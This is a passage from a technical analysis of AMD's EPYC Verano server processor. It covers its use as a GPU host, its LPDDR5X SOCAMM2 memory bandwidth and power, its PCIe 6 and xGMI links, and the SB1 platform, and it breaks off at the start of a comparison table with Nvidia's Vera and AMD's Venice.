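| One thread, 10 million cycles | 1.89 milliseconds | 2.44 milliseconds |
| 1,152 tests, one billion cycles each | 4.44 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The launch takes 29% longer on the dense version, and its other 191 cores cannot shorten it. If the GPUs compute for 10 milliseconds per round and stand idle during each launch, a round takes 11.89 milliseconds with the fast cores and 12.44 with the dense ones. The same GPUs therefore produce about 4% less with the dense cores, and this loss applies to every accelerator that waits for the processor. Software that prepares the next launch while the GPUs are still working would reduce the loss.

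The dense version runs the program tests in less than half the time. It would still be about twice as fast if all cores could hold their highest speed, so this result does not depend much on the assumed clocks.

Many jobs mix the two kinds of work. A build system, for instance, compiles hundreds of files in parallel and then links them into one program, often mainly on one thread. Under the same assumptions, the fast version finishes first if more than about 3.5% of the cycles have to run on a single thread. The dense version is clearly faster only when nearly all the work can run in parallel.

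Actual differences will probably be smaller, because programs often wait for memory or storage. That may be why a much higher clock speed helped a single agent so little in tests by Adiletta and colleagues. The dense version may also lose some of its lead on parallel work, because its 192 cores share the same total memory bandwidth that the fast version divides among 72.

### Which version should feed the GPUs?

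The 72-core version looks like the better host because it has the higher clock speed that launches need, and 72 cores should be enough. Chung and colleagues tested at most eight cores per GPU, and a 72-core Verano could give nine cores to each of eight GPUs, or 18 to each of four. This version also fits AMD's description of the EPYC 9006 LP. AMD promises "high AI throughput with high frequency" and recommends high-frequency hosts for keeping GPUs busy.

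The dense version has no such speed advantage, since its 4.1 GHz only matches the 256-core Venice. A customer would choose it for the combination of many threads with Verano's memory and links. AMD has not explained what a 192-core host is for, but there are at least three plausible uses.

Some AI systems have to decompress large numbers of images or videos, or search big document collections, before the GPUs can start. This data preparation divides well among many cores. If it takes longer than launching the GPU kernels, a host with 192 cores would keep the GPUs busier than one with 72.

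Another is running agent sandboxes next to the accelerators. A 192-core processor could reserve two CCDs, or 64 cores, for the serving software and leave 128 cores for the agents' tools. That would still provide eight cores for each of eight GPUs. Each CCD has its own L3 cache, so the sandboxes could not push the serving software's data out of L3. Separating the CCDs would probably solve only part of the problem, though, because the sandboxes and the serving software would still compete for main memory. Cheng and colleagues had to move the most memory-intensive programs to a second processor.

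The dense version could also work without accelerators, in the general-purpose role that StorageReview reported in July. Many slower cores suit that role better than fewer fast ones if the software has enough parallel work for them.

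## Memory: LPDDR5X on replaceable modules

Both versions of Verano have 24 memory channels, compared with 16 on the largest Venice, but only half of Venice's maximum memory bandwidth, because each channel is narrower and slower. In exchange, AMD expects the memory to use less power and fit more easily into a crowded rack.

### Controllers, dies, channels and modules

Coverage of Verano's memory often mixes up four kinds of part:

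| Part | What it does | Number in Verano |
|---|---|---|
| Memory controller | Puts reads and writes in order, sends commands to the memory chips and makes them refresh their contents | 4 |
| Controller die | The chiplet that holds a memory controller | 4 |
| Channel | Carries data between controller and memory, independently of the other channels | 24 |
| Module | The replaceable circuit board that holds the memory chips | Probably 6 |

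According to ServerNews, each of Verano's two I/O dies connects to two controller dies with six channels each, for a total of 24 channels. StorageReview and TecStudio confirm the total but not how the channels divide among the dies. The chip that Su showed in October was described as having two I/O dies and four memory controllers, which fits the ServerNews account.

When a core needs data that is not in any of its caches, the request goes from the CCD to an I/O die, and then to the controller die that handles that address. The controller sends a command over one of its six channels, and the memory chips return the data by the same route. In EPYC 9005 the controllers are part of the I/O die, so a request in Verano passes through one more chip.

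AMD probably separated the dies so that it could change the type of memory by designing a new controller die and keeping most of the I/O die. The disadvantage is that every crossing between dies uses some time and energy. ServerNews reports that AMD connects the dies with a bridge technology called EFB, which improves energy efficiency.

Some coverage gives fewer than 24 channels. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Verano and Venice-X Zen 6 CPUs Will Target AI* placed Verano on the SP8 platform and stated that it "may support up to eight memory channels". Eight is correct for Venice on SP8, so the mistaken figure probably came from that configuration.

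### Why 24 channels carry less than 16

Channel widths vary even among low-power memories. The basic LPDDR5X channel is 16 bits (2 bytes) wide, according to HotHardware's *AMD Medusa Halo With Up To 24 Cores May Use LPDDR6*. TechPowerUp gives 32 bits (4 bytes) per channel for laptop modules with LPDDR5. Venice's DDR5 channels are 8 bytes wide.

AMD's November slides give a speed of up to 8,533 million transfers per second and a total of up to 0.8 TB/s for Verano. Only one of the three widths produces that total:

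- 24 channels × 2 bytes × 8,533 million per second = 410 GB/s
- 24 channels × 4 bytes × 8,533 million per second = 819 GB/s
- 24 channels × 8 bytes × 8,533 million per second = 1,638 GB/s

Verano's channels are therefore 4 bytes wide. Using the DDR5 width instead would give a bandwidth of 1,638 GB/s, the same as Venice's maximum, and make the two processors incorrectly appear equal.

With all channels working, Verano moves 96 bytes per transfer, three quarters of Venice's 128. It also makes two thirds as many transfers per second as Venice with the fastest modules, so it has half the bandwidth. At those speeds, one Venice channel carries as much as three Verano channels.

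Venice reaches its maximum only with MRDIMMs, the faster of the two types of DDR5 module that it supports. As xpu.pub explains, an MRDIMM has two sets of memory chips and interleaves their data, so the connection to the processor can run faster than either set could alone. With RDIMMs, the standard server modules, Venice runs at 8,000 million transfers per second, and Verano comes much closer. The table also includes EPYC 9005:

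| Processor and memory | Channels | Total bandwidth | Per core, most fast cores | Per core, most dense cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verano, LPDDR5X | 24 | 819 GB/s | 11.4 GB/s (72) | 4.3 GB/s (192) |
| Venice SP7, MRDIMM | 16 | 1,638 GB/s | 17.1 GB/s (96) | 6.4 GB/s (256) |
| Venice SP7, RDIMM | 16 | 1,024 GB/s | 10.7 GB/s (96) | 4.0 GB/s (256) |
| EPYC 9005 | 12 | 614 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s (128) | 3.2 GB/s (192) |

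All of these are theoretical maximums. Real programs get less, partly because memory chips pause to refresh and the channel loses time when it switches between reading and writing.

Verano has about as much memory bandwidth per core as a Venice with ordinary modules (RDIMMs). The 72-core version has slightly more per core than the 96-core Venice with RDIMMs, and more than twice as much as a full EPYC 9005. The 192-core version has much less per core. If every core read from memory at once, each could fetch only about one byte per clock cycle at 4.1 GHz.

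How much a program slows down with less bandwidth depends on how often it accesses memory. Moving from RDIMMs to MRDIMMs raises Venice's memory bandwidth by 60%, but in AMD's results, reported by StorageReview, it sped up GROMACS, which simulates molecules, by only 11% and the weather model WRF by 29%. Both programs use memory more heavily than most software does, so halving the bandwidth would slow many ordinary programs by far less than half.

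A host processor's link to its accelerators may be a tighter limit than its memory. In another AMD test that StorageReview describes, a GPU read the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model from the host's memory over 16 lanes of PCIe 5. The link ran at 89% to 95% of its maximum, while memory reads stayed below 10% of their maximum. Such a link carries at most about 64 GB/s in each direction, and PCIe 6 doubles that to 128 GB/s. Four accelerators reading over PCIe 6 at full speed would need 512 GB/s, or 63% of Verano's memory bandwidth. Eight would need 1,024 GB/s, which is more than Verano's memory can supply.

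Half of Venice's memory bandwidth is probably enough for a few accelerators, at least over PCIe. The margin is smaller over Verano's xGMI links, which are faster. The cores also need some of this bandwidth to prepare data, so the lower bandwidth would be most noticeable when they do this while several accelerators read at full speed.

### How six modules make 1.5 TB

AMD gives Verano a maximum of 1.5 TB of memory per socket, on SOCAMM2 modules. The American memory maker Micron announced a 256 GB version of this module in March 2026, a third larger than the previous maximum of 192 GB, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* explains how Micron reaches that capacity. Each memory die holds 32 gigabits, or 4 GB. Micron stacks sixteen dies in a package and puts four packages on a module:

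- 16 dies × 4 GB = 64 GB per package
- 4 packages × 64 GB = 256 GB per module
- 6 modules × 256 GB = 1,536 GB, or 1.5 TB

Six modules of 256 GB or eight of 192 GB would each give 1,536 GB, so the capacity alone does not show how many modules there are. The width of a module can help decide, but JEDEC, which sets memory standards, gave only a speed when it announced SOCAMM2. LPCAMM2, the related laptop module, is 128 bits wide according to TechPowerUp, enough for four 32-bit channels. If SOCAMM2 has the same width, Verano's 24 channels need exactly six modules, and each must hold 256 GB to reach 1.5 TB.

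Six modules do not divide evenly among four controller dies. Each die has enough channels for one and a half modules, so two neighboring dies would have to share a module, with two of its channels going to each die. This is possible because the channels work independently, but it would make the circuit board harder to lay out. Six is the most likely number, but AMD has not confirmed it.

Sources count memory channels differently, which easily causes confusion. HotHardware's article says that a processor with "8-channel memory" could have 2 TB of the new modules, which is correct only if each 256 GB module counts as one channel. Verano has 6 channels by that count, 24 by AMD's, and 48 if you count the basic 16-bit channels of LPDDR5X. The bandwidth is the same in each case.

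Venice could hold 4 TB, 2.7 times as much as Verano, with one 256 GB DDR5 RDIMM on each of its 16 channels. Micron has sampled modules of this size, according to StorageNewsletter's *Micron Redefines AI Performance with Sampling of 256GB DDR5 Server Module* (2026). SP8 processors could also reach 4 TB with eight channels, because they accept two modules per channel.

A host processor may not need that much memory. AMD's 2026 accelerator rack, Helios, has 1 TB of DDR5 for each host processor, according to StorageReview, so a full Verano would have 50% more. Capacity is more of a concern for the dense version if customers use it for agent sandboxes. Its 192 cores would have 8 GB each, compared with 21 GB for each of the 72 fast cores. Li and colleagues found that memory is one of the limits when sandboxes share a processor.

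AMD has two ways of easing memory limits on its servers, though it has not promised either for Verano. One is CXL, which attaches extra memory over the same physical connections as PCIe. 박 reports that AMD and Samsung demonstrated memory expansion with CXL at the October summit. The other is MEXT, which uses AI to help manage memory. *AMD MEXT* (Schilling, 2026) describes it as a way to reduce how much memory servers need, and AMD (2026) includes it in a white paper on Venice.

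Wccftech's *JEDEC Previews LPDDR6 Memory With SOCAMM2 Modules & 512 GB Capacities* reports that JEDEC is developing a SOCAMM2 module for LPDDR6 and expects capacities of up to 512 GB. Verano cannot use these modules because its memory controllers work with LPDDR5X. LPDDR6 channels are also wider, at 48 bits on a module instead of 32. A later processor could use LPDDR6, perhaps with new controller dies.

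### Where the power saving comes from

AMD lists "system power savings with LPDDR memory" as one of the EPYC 9006 LP's three advantages. The savings have several causes, and the effect of voltage is the easiest to calculate.

Sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. Micron's *LPDDR5X CAMM2 Technical Brief* gives 1.05 volts for the memory chips and 0.5 volts for the data lines. DDR5 uses 1.1 volts for both. At 0.5 volts, charging the same wire takes (0.5 ÷ 1.1)² = 0.21 times as much energy, a saving of almost 80%. The same formula gives a saving of only 9% inside the chips, where the voltages are nearly equal. The total saving therefore depends on how much of the energy is used in the chips and how much in the wires.

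LPDDR5X also saves power when idle. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so they have to refresh it many times a second, even when no data is being read or written. Because phones go unused for most of the day, engineers gave LPDDR idle modes that use very little power. These modes help a server only if its memory is often idle.

Finally, LPDDR5X needs fewer helper chips. An RDIMM has a register chip that repeats the processor's commands for the module's many memory chips, and an MRDIMM also has buffers that combine the data from its two sets of memory chips. These parts allow large capacities and high speeds, but they also use power.

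ServerNews reports, citing AMD, that Verano's memory uses 30% to 40% less power than DDR5 RDIMMs or MRDIMMs at comparable bandwidth. TecStudio describes the same comparison without the percentages. The saving applies only to the memory. The comparison doesn't cover a Venice with MRDIMMs on all 16 channels, because that machine can move twice as much data. Eight channels of MRDIMMs are a fairer match, since they also provide 819 GB/s.

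A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the saving. Micron's brief puts the energy of its laptop module at 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. At Verano's full bandwidth:

819 billion bytes per second × 8 bits × 4 picojoules = 26 watts

If this is 30% to 40% less than DDR5 would use, DDR5 would use 37 to 44 watts, and Verano saves 11 to 17 watts per processor. The true figures are probably higher, because a 256 GB server module has many more dies to refresh than a laptop module of at most 64 GB. Even so, the saving is small compared with the several hundred watts a server processor uses.

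Micron claims a larger power saving than AMD does. According to HotHardware, Micron says SOCAMM2 modules use 67% less power than RDIMMs. The two companies may have used different workloads or DDR5 modules in their comparisons. AMD's figure is the better guide to Verano because it applies to this processor and the comparison includes MRDIMMs.

Verano's memory power advantage would look larger against a server full of older, smaller DDR5 modules than against one with the DDR5 on sale in late 2027. Micron says one of its new 256 GB RDIMMs uses over 40% less power than two 128 GB modules, which is as large as the saving AMD reports for LPDDR5X.

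AMD's interest in saving a few dozen watts makes more sense at the level of a rack. A data center can supply each rack with only so much power, so whatever the memory doesn't use is available for processors or accelerators. StorageReview reports that Venice already gives the processor and its memory modules one power budget within a server and shifts watts to whichever needs them. If Verano does the same, its cores could run slightly faster on the power the memory saves.

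### Soldered, flat or upright

Manufacturers originally soldered LPDDR5X to the circuit board, close to the processor, because fast signals at a low voltage need short, clean connections. This works well in phones, where users don't add memory. AMD names soldering as the one obstacle to using LPDDR5 in servers, since it limits upgrades and complicates maintenance.

Nvidia accepted that disadvantage in Grace, the server processor before Vera. A comparison on AMD's page for the EPYC 8005 lists the two-processor version of Grace with up to 960 GB of LPDDR5X inside the package. A technician can't replace that memory separately if it fails. StorageReview points out that one failure in soldered memory could mean scrapping a whole board, including processors that still work.

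SOCAMM2 is meant to keep the connections short while making the memory replaceable. The module lies flat on the board, and pressure holds its contacts against matching contacts below. An upright DDR5 module instead has its contacts along one edge, which fits into a slot.

| | Soldered LPDDR5X | SOCAMM2 | Upright DDR5 module |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a failure | Replace the board or package | Replace the module | Replace the module |
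| More memory later | No | Yes, with larger modules | Yes, with larger or additional modules |
| Airflow | Little obstruction | Little obstruction | Air has to pass between tall modules |
| Liquid cooling | A flat plate can cover the chips | A flat plate can cover the modules | Needs parts that reach between the modules |

The modules' flat shape matters most in liquid-cooled racks, where coolant flows through metal cold plates that work best on flat surfaces. AMD expects horizontal modules to allow simpler cold plates, or better airflow in fan-cooled servers. But a technician has to remove any cold plate covering the modules before replacing one, so a repair may take longer than with an upright module in an air-cooled server.

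Modules are also useful only if more than one company supplies them. AMD writes that the earlier SOCAMM designs were proprietary and changed quickly. SOCAMM2 has a JEDEC standard, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung introduces SOCAMM2 LPDDR5X memory module for AI data centers* reports that the standard is meant to make modules from different makers interchangeable, as RDIMMs are. JEDEC's plan includes a small chip on each module that identifies the module to the server and reports its condition.

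The standard allows up to 9,600 million transfers per second if the signal quality on the board is good enough. Nvidia's Vera runs at that speed. At that rate, Verano would have 922 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 12.5% more than AMD has announced. AMD may have chosen the lower speed because it makes signals easier to keep clean, or because faster modules are harder to get.

### The wait for each piece of data

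Bandwidth is the amount of data memory can deliver per second, and latency is how long a core waits for a particular piece of data. A processor with plenty of bandwidth can still be slow when each step of the work depends on data from the previous one.

AMD's published figures for Verano do not include memory latency, but it is probably longer than Venice's for two reasons. LPDDR usually takes longer to respond than DDR because its designers prioritized low power and few wires. Each request also has to pass through a separate controller die on the way out and on the way back.

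A core running at 5.3 GHz goes through 5.3 clock cycles per nanosecond. If Verano's memory took, as an assumed example, 20 nanoseconds longer to respond, a core with nothing else to do would lose 106 cycles on every access. Latency could therefore offset part of the advantage of fast cores in tasks such as launching work on the GPUs, which involves many small steps in a fixed order.

The caches are the main protection. Serving software runs the same code for every token, and much of what it needs should stay in the 48 MB of L3 cache on a fast CCD. The tables used to convert text to tokens probably fit there too. Searches in large databases benefit less because each lookup may need a different part of memory.

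Latency also rises when memory is busy because requests queue. Queuing will affect the 192-core version sooner, as it has less than half as much bandwidth per core. Independent tests of Verano should therefore measure latency on both an idle and a loaded processor.

### Errors in memory

A stored bit sometimes flips, for example because of a weak memory cell or a stray particle. Servers guard against this with error-correcting code (ECC). They store extra check bits with the data, recalculate them when reading, and use any mismatch to find and repair the wrong bit.

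DDR5 server modules have several layers of such protection. As Rangarajan explained in April, ECC inside each chip handles faults in individual cells. ECC on the module can also correct errors that affect several bits or arise on the connection. Many modules have spare memory too, so the server can keep running after a part fails.

LPDDR5X lacks some of the reliability features of RDIMMs because it was designed for phones, which don't have to run for years without a restart. It can still be used with ECC, as it is in Grace. The module makers are working on additional chips, software and controller features, but AMD expects even the improved modules to need more work before they match RDIMMs.

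Some of these methods reduce usable memory. If a module has no extra chips for check bits, the controller has to store them in ordinary memory. Reserving one sixteenth of a fully populated Verano's memory, for example, would leave 1,440 GB of the 1,536 GB, and reading the check bits would use some of the bandwidth. AMD has not announced which method Verano uses. For LPDDR6, JEDEC plans a reserved area of adjustable size, so that each data center can choose the balance between capacity and reliability.

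For now, AMD recommends LPDDR5X mostly for software that tolerates such faults. By contrast, a single memory error could have ruined StorageReview's record calculation of pi, which ran for 110 days on a server with 1.5 TB of DDR5, the same capacity as a full Verano.

Serving an AI model tolerates faults better, because a request typically lasts only seconds or minutes and the software can send a crashed host's requests to another host. But a crash also idles every accelerator attached to that host, and an undetected error could produce wrong output without causing a crash. The general-purpose work that some customers plan to run on Verano may be less tolerant of such faults, particularly if it includes databases.

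### Competition for the same chips

Verano will need LPDDR memory, which phone makers also depend on. Mujtaba warned in April that Nvidia's Vera, a planned Tesla chip and several Intel accelerators would use it too, in a market already short of supply. A Verano with 1.5 TB has as much memory as 96 phones with 16 GB each, and contains 384 memory dies if it uses Micron's 256 GB modules.

The three large suppliers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, have all announced or demonstrated SOCAMM2 products, according to AMD. A common standard should let AMD's customers buy from any of them. Nvidia can buy from the same three, so the standard gives buyers more choice of supplier but doesn't increase the number of chips. Su visited South Korea on 7 October 2026 and said that AMD was still looking for ways to work with Samsung on memory and chip manufacturing, 박 reports.

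AMD's *Navigating an Evolving Server Memory Market* advises customers to choose the right amount of memory for each server and not to delay upgrades because of shortages. For Verano, this could mean installing less than 1.5 TB. Using smaller modules might be a better way to save than leaving channels empty, because each empty module position would remove a sixth of the bandwidth.

DDR5 is also in short supply, so LPDDR5X does not have to be cheap to compete with it. But Verano can use only LPDDR5X, which is a risk. If SOCAMM2 modules run short in late 2027, a customer with enough DDR5 would have to choose the high-frequency Venice as the host processor instead, along with a server board that supports it.

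## Links to the accelerators, socket and power

Verano has 96 lanes for accelerators, network cards and storage. A lane carries up to 64 Gb/s in each direction as PCIe 6 and up to 112 Gb/s as xGMI, so an AMD accelerator could fetch data from host memory up to 1.75 times as fast over xGMI. But if four accelerators read as fast as possible over 16 lanes each, memory bandwidth would limit them before the links did. Verano needs its own circuit board because it fits neither of the Venice sockets.

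### How data reaches a GPU

A coding agent can create a lot of traffic on these links. While its tests run in a sandbox, the serving software may move the model's saved work on the agent's prompt (the KV cache) from the GPU to host memory, which makes room for other users. When the test results arrive, the GPU needs the KV cache back:

1. A core of the host processor writes a short command with the location of the data, its destination and its length, and notifies the GPU.
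2. The GPU's copy engine, a circuit that moves data while the rest of the GPU computes, sends read requests over the link.
3. The I/O die checks whether any of the processor's caches holds a newer version of the data. If not, it forwards the request to the controller die for that address.
4. The data comes back through the I/O die and over the link, and the copy engine writes it into the GPU's own memory.
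5. The GPU reports that the copy is complete, and the host launches the next round of work.

The core only starts the transfer, so its clock speed hardly affects how long a large copy takes. The slowest part of the route, often the link, limits the transfer speed. For example, a 20 GB KV cache takes at least 0.16 seconds to copy over 16 lanes of PCIe 6 and at least 0.09 seconds over 16 lanes of xGMI.

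Much of the host's other traffic consists of small messages. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, takes about 3 microseconds to transmit over the PCIe link, and a 64-byte launch command takes half a nanosecond. For messages this small, the fixed delay in the circuits at both ends matters far more than bandwidth. AMD has not published this delay for Verano's xGMI, so it is unclear whether the faster link would speed up launches.

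### PCIe 6 and xGMI

Both links send bits one at a time over pairs of wires, with one pair for each direction in every lane. Circuits called SerDes at each end convert the chip's parallel data into a fast serial stream and back. In an older EPYC generation, according to ServeTheHome, the same SerDes can handle both PCIe and Infinity Fabric, the AMD interconnect that includes xGMI, so the two can share connections.

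PCIe 6 has twice the bandwidth per lane of the previous version, as AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* points out. It uses four voltage levels instead of two, so each signal carries two bits instead of one. The levels are closer together and easier to confuse, so PCIe 6 also sends extra data for correcting errors.

Verano's xGMI is faster still. Its 112 Gb/s is 3.5 times the maximum of 32 Gb/s per lane that AMD gives for xGMI in EPYC 9005. The 112 Gb/s figure makes sense only as the speed of one lane, although TweakTown presents it as Verano's "CPU-to-GPU bandwidth", which makes it look like a total. A total of 112 Gb/s would be only 14 GB/s, less than a quarter of what 16 lanes of the older PCIe 5 can carry.

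The two links also differ in how they keep copies of data consistent, a property called cache coherence. When a core changes a number in host memory, the new value may stay in the core's cache for a while before it is written to memory. A GPU that reads the number over PCIe still gets the new value, because the I/O die checks the processor's caches first. But if the GPU keeps its own copy and the core changes the number again, ordinary PCIe has no message to tell the GPU that its copy is out of date. Software has to prevent the resulting errors, for example by making the GPU discard its copies before each round of work.

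xGMI can carry the messages that keep caches consistent, as it does between the two processors of an EPYC 9005 server. Before a core changes shared data, the hardware can find other copies and mark them as invalid. If an accelerator takes part in this system, both chips can work on one set of data and the programmer has fewer copies to manage. This is most useful for small, frequently changing data such as work queues. A GPU still reads host memory much more slowly than its own, so it is usually better to copy a large block that the GPU will use many times.

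Coherence between host and accelerators predates Verano. StorageReview reports that the Venice processors in Helios join the rack's shared coherent memory over Infinity Fabric, while ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* lists PCIe 6 as the connection between Venice and the accelerators. Both could be right if the connection can carry either kind of traffic. AMD has not published how much of host and accelerator memory Verano will keep coherent.

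xpu.pub notes that AMD's own GPUs use xGMI. Another company's accelerator would normally connect to Verano over PCIe, at the lower speed.

### Ninety-six lanes

According to ServerNews, each of Verano's two I/O dies has 48 lanes that run at 64 Gb/s and 8 that run at 16 Gb/s, the speed of PCIe 4. That makes 96 fast lanes and 16 slow ones in total. The slow lanes would suit devices such as a boot drive or a management controller.

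ServerNews is the only source for this layout, but the number of fast lanes is plausible because a single Venice processor in the SP7 socket also has 96. AMD may have kept much of the Venice I/O die. ServerNews also reports that the xGMI links can run at 112 Gb/s, but does not specify whether all 96 lanes can do so at once.

Some articles give 128 lanes for Venice on SP7. Mujtaba's *AMD Goes Bigger With EPYC Venice and Verano* lists 128 as the total for a server with two processors. Two processors have 192 fast lanes, and if each uses 32 to connect to the other, 128 remain for devices. StorageReview reports that some two-processor AI hosts have 160 usable lanes because they use a narrower connection between the processors. That total is consistent with each processor using 16 lanes for the connection instead of 32.

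AMD has not announced a two-processor Verano server. If it builds one, the link between the processors would probably use lanes that could otherwise connect accelerators or the network.

### Where the limit lies

For the usual 16 lanes, the maximum bandwidth in each direction is:

- PCIe 6: 16 × 64 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s
- xGMI: 16 × 112 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 224 GB/s

The next table applies these speeds to 100 GB of data in host memory. In the last row, four accelerators each fetch a different 100 GB at the same time.

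| | PCIe 6 | xGMI |
|---|---|---|
| One link, each way | 128 GB/s | 224 GB/s |
| 100 GB to one accelerator | 0.78 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Four links together, each way | 512 GB/s | 896 GB/s |
| 100 GB to each of four accelerators | 0.78 seconds | 0.49 seconds |

Four xGMI links could carry 896 GB/s, but Verano's memory supplies at most 819 GB/s, so the last transfer takes 400 GB ÷ 819 GB/s = 0.49 seconds instead of 0.45. With up to three accelerators, the links limit the transfer speed, and over PCIe 6 they do so even with four.

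All these times are minimums. PCIe 6 sends data in 256-byte blocks, of which 236 bytes are available for packets, including their headers. The block format alone lowers 128 GB/s to 118 GB/s and raises the time to transfer 100 GB to 0.85 seconds. Memory also falls short of its maximum bandwidth in practice, so three busy xGMI links, which can carry 672 GB/s, might already come close to what memory can deliver.

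StorageReview reports an expected speedup of 1.8 to 1.9 times from PCIe 6 for the AMD test in which a GPU read a model's weights from host memory. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up about 60 GB. Sending them all once over 16 lanes takes at least 0.94 seconds with PCIe 5, 0.47 with PCIe 6 and 0.27 with Verano's xGMI. StorageReview cautions that the gain applies only to this kind of work. A model that fits in the GPU's own memory would gain much less.

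AMD has not published the number of lanes per accelerator for Verano and the MI500, which affects whether memory bandwidth could be a problem. If Verano serves four accelerators, as Venice does in Helios, and gives each 16 lanes, the accelerators use 64 lanes and leave 32 for everything else. With only eight lanes each, four accelerators could draw at most 448 GB/s over xGMI, and memory bandwidth would rarely be a problem.

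Transfers may be slower for data that is not yet in host memory. The remaining 32 lanes can bring in at most 256 GB/s from network cards and drives over PCIe 6. Loading the example's 400 GB over these lanes would take at least 1.56 seconds, however fast the accelerators' links were. Each byte would also use memory bandwidth twice, once when it arrives and once when the GPU reads it.

Two Venice features could reduce the load on memory and cores if Verano has them too. According to StorageReview, one places incoming network data directly in the cache, and the other, called SDXI, copies data within memory without using the cores. In some systems, a network card can also send data straight to an accelerator, bypassing host memory. When several accelerators need the same data, the host can send it to one of them, which passes it to the others over the accelerators' own links.

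### Links inside the package

On the way to an accelerator, data also crosses several links between Verano's own dies. In EPYC 9005, each CCD connects to the I/O die through a separate link that AMD calls GMI. Verano adds at least two more kinds of link, one between the two I/O dies and another between each I/O die and its memory controller dies.

AMD has used EFB, the name of the bridge technology between the dies, to mean "elevated fanout bridge" since its Instinct MI200 accelerators of 2021. ServerNews expands it as "Efficient Fabric Bridge", which is probably a mistake. An elevated fanout bridge is a small piece of silicon that lies under the edges of two neighboring dies and carries the wires between them.

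Silicon can hold much finer wires than the base of an ordinary package, so engineers can use many slow wires instead of a few fast ones. Slow wires need simpler circuits and less energy per bit. If an ordinary link took 2 picojoules per bit and a silicon bridge took 0.5, for example, one crossing at Verano's full memory bandwidth would use 13 watts over the ordinary link and 3 watts over the bridge. Data going from memory to a core makes at least two crossings, so the saving could be as large as the one from LPDDR5X itself. It isn't clear which of Verano's dies the bridges connect.

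The connection between the two I/O dies could become a bottleneck. Each die has half of the memory channels, which provide 410 GB/s of bandwidth, and half of the fast lanes, enough for three 16-lane links. Four accelerators would probably connect two to each die. Processors usually spread data across all their memory channels, so about half of what each accelerator reads would come from the other die's memory. With the memory at full speed, about 205 GB/s would cross between the dies in each direction. AMD has not published the bandwidth of this connection.

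ServerNews also reports an improved path between the CCDs and the I/O dies, including better handling of 32-byte responses to probes, which are messages that check whether a cache holds a particular piece of data. When an accelerator requests data that a core has just changed, the newest version may have to come from that core's CCD instead of from memory. Handling these responses faster would help a processor that shares data with accelerators, although AMD has not given a measured gain.

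### Why Verano needs its own board

Each contact in a socket has a fixed function, and on an SP7 or SP8 board the memory contacts connect to DDR5 slots. An adapter for SOCAMM2 modules would make the wires too long for LPDDR5X.

Verano also needs more data lines than SP8 has. Its 24 channels need 24 × 32 = 768, while SP8's eight DDR5 channels have 8 × 64 = 512, or 640 with the lines for error correction. SP7 has more than enough lines, but its boards connect them to DDR5 slots.

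| | SP7 | SP8 | SB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Venice, Venice-X | Venice | Verano |
| Memory channels | 16 DDR5 | 8 DDR5 | 24 LPDDR5X |
| Fast lanes, one processor | 96 | 128 | 96 |
| Size | 123.6 × 100.6 mm | 123.9 × 80.9 mm | Not published |
| Reported power | About 600 W | 350–400 W | Up to 500 W |

The early evidence linking Verano to SP8 was weak. In June 2026, Mujtaba reported the dimensions of the two new sockets from HELM Technology, a Taiwanese component maker, and described SP8 as the socket for Verano, but the article's main picture reverses the labels and puts Verano on SP7. Mujtaba also expected Verano to be a cheaper processor with DDR5 memory, which would have suited SP8.

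Tom's Hardware still placed Verano on SP8 after the July event, although the same article lists eight memory channels for SP8 and 24 for Verano.

Dynatron's listing for a cooler called SB1-4U-ACTIVE revealed the name SB1. HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026) reported the listing on 5 October, three days before Shilov did. "4U" means the cooler is for a server four rack units high, about 18 centimeters, and "active" means it has its own fan. So at least one supplier expects customers to use the platform in air-cooled machines as well as in dense liquid-cooled racks.

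AMD confirmed the SB1 name in its November presentation, which placed Verano on the SB1 platform, according to TecStudio and ServerNews. A platform does not necessarily include a socket, and AMD has not published a drawing of the mount, so Verano may still be soldered to its board. If it is, a technician could not replace the processor without replacing the board.

### The 500-watt limit

According to TecStudio and ServerNews, SB1 allows up to 500 watts for "compute". This limit applies to the platform, so individual Verano models may use less. AMD has not published a power rating for any of them.

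The word "compute" is also ambiguous. For the EPYC 9006 series, AMD has replaced its older power rating, TDP, with "Default CPU Power", which covers both the compute and I/O dies. If the 500 watts refers to Default CPU Power, it includes the I/O dies but not the memory modules. If it covers only the compute dies, the whole processor could use noticeably more.

If the first meaning is right, the 72-core Verano has up to 6.9 watts per core. The EPYC 9686F, the fast 96-core Venice, has 5.2 watts per core from the same 500 watts. The extra third per core may help Verano reach its higher clock speed, or hold a high speed with more cores busy. The comparison is rough because the I/O dies also use some of the power, and Verano's faster links may make them use more.

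The 192-core version would have 2.6 watts per core, slightly more than the 2.3 watts of the 256-core Venice at 600 watts.

How the processor distributes power may matter as much as its total power. StorageReview describes a Venice feature called FAST, which keeps chosen cores at a high frequency and runs the others more slowly. On a host processor, the chosen cores could launch work on the GPUs while the rest prepare data. Another feature, UBPS, limits power when the processor is lightly loaded. This makes power use more predictable but removes the usual speed boost. An operator who wants fast launches from a mostly idle host would probably switch UBPS off. AMD has not confirmed either feature for Verano.

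### What this means for owners of Venice boards

Upgrading a Venice server to Verano requires a new board and new memory as well as a new processor. The cooler will probably need replacing too, since Dynatron lists a separate model for SB1. Network cards and drives could move to the new machine if it has suitable slots, because PCIe devices generally work with older and newer versions of the standard.

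It is less certain which accelerators will work with Verano. A PCIe accelerator could, but without the speed of xGMI. Both the accelerator and the board must support xGMI to use it, and AMD has designed Verano for the MI500 generation.

Verano makes more sense in a new machine than as an upgrade for an old one. Owners of SP7 boards can still upgrade to other processors that use that socket. For example, an owner who mainly needs more cache could move to Venice-X and keep the board and its DDR5, if the server maker supports the new processor.

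## Verano compared with Vera and Venice as a host processor

Verano's main competitors as a host processor for GPUs are Nvidia's Vera and AMD's high-frequency Venice, which both precede it by about a year. Vera has the fastest link to its GPUs, Venice supports the most memory, and the 72-core Verano has the highest published clock speed.

| | Verano, 72-core version | Vera | Venice, EPYC 9686F |
|---|---|---|---|
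| Cores / threads | 72 / 144 | 88 / 176 | 96 / 192 |
| Base clock | Not published | Not published | 3.4 GHz |
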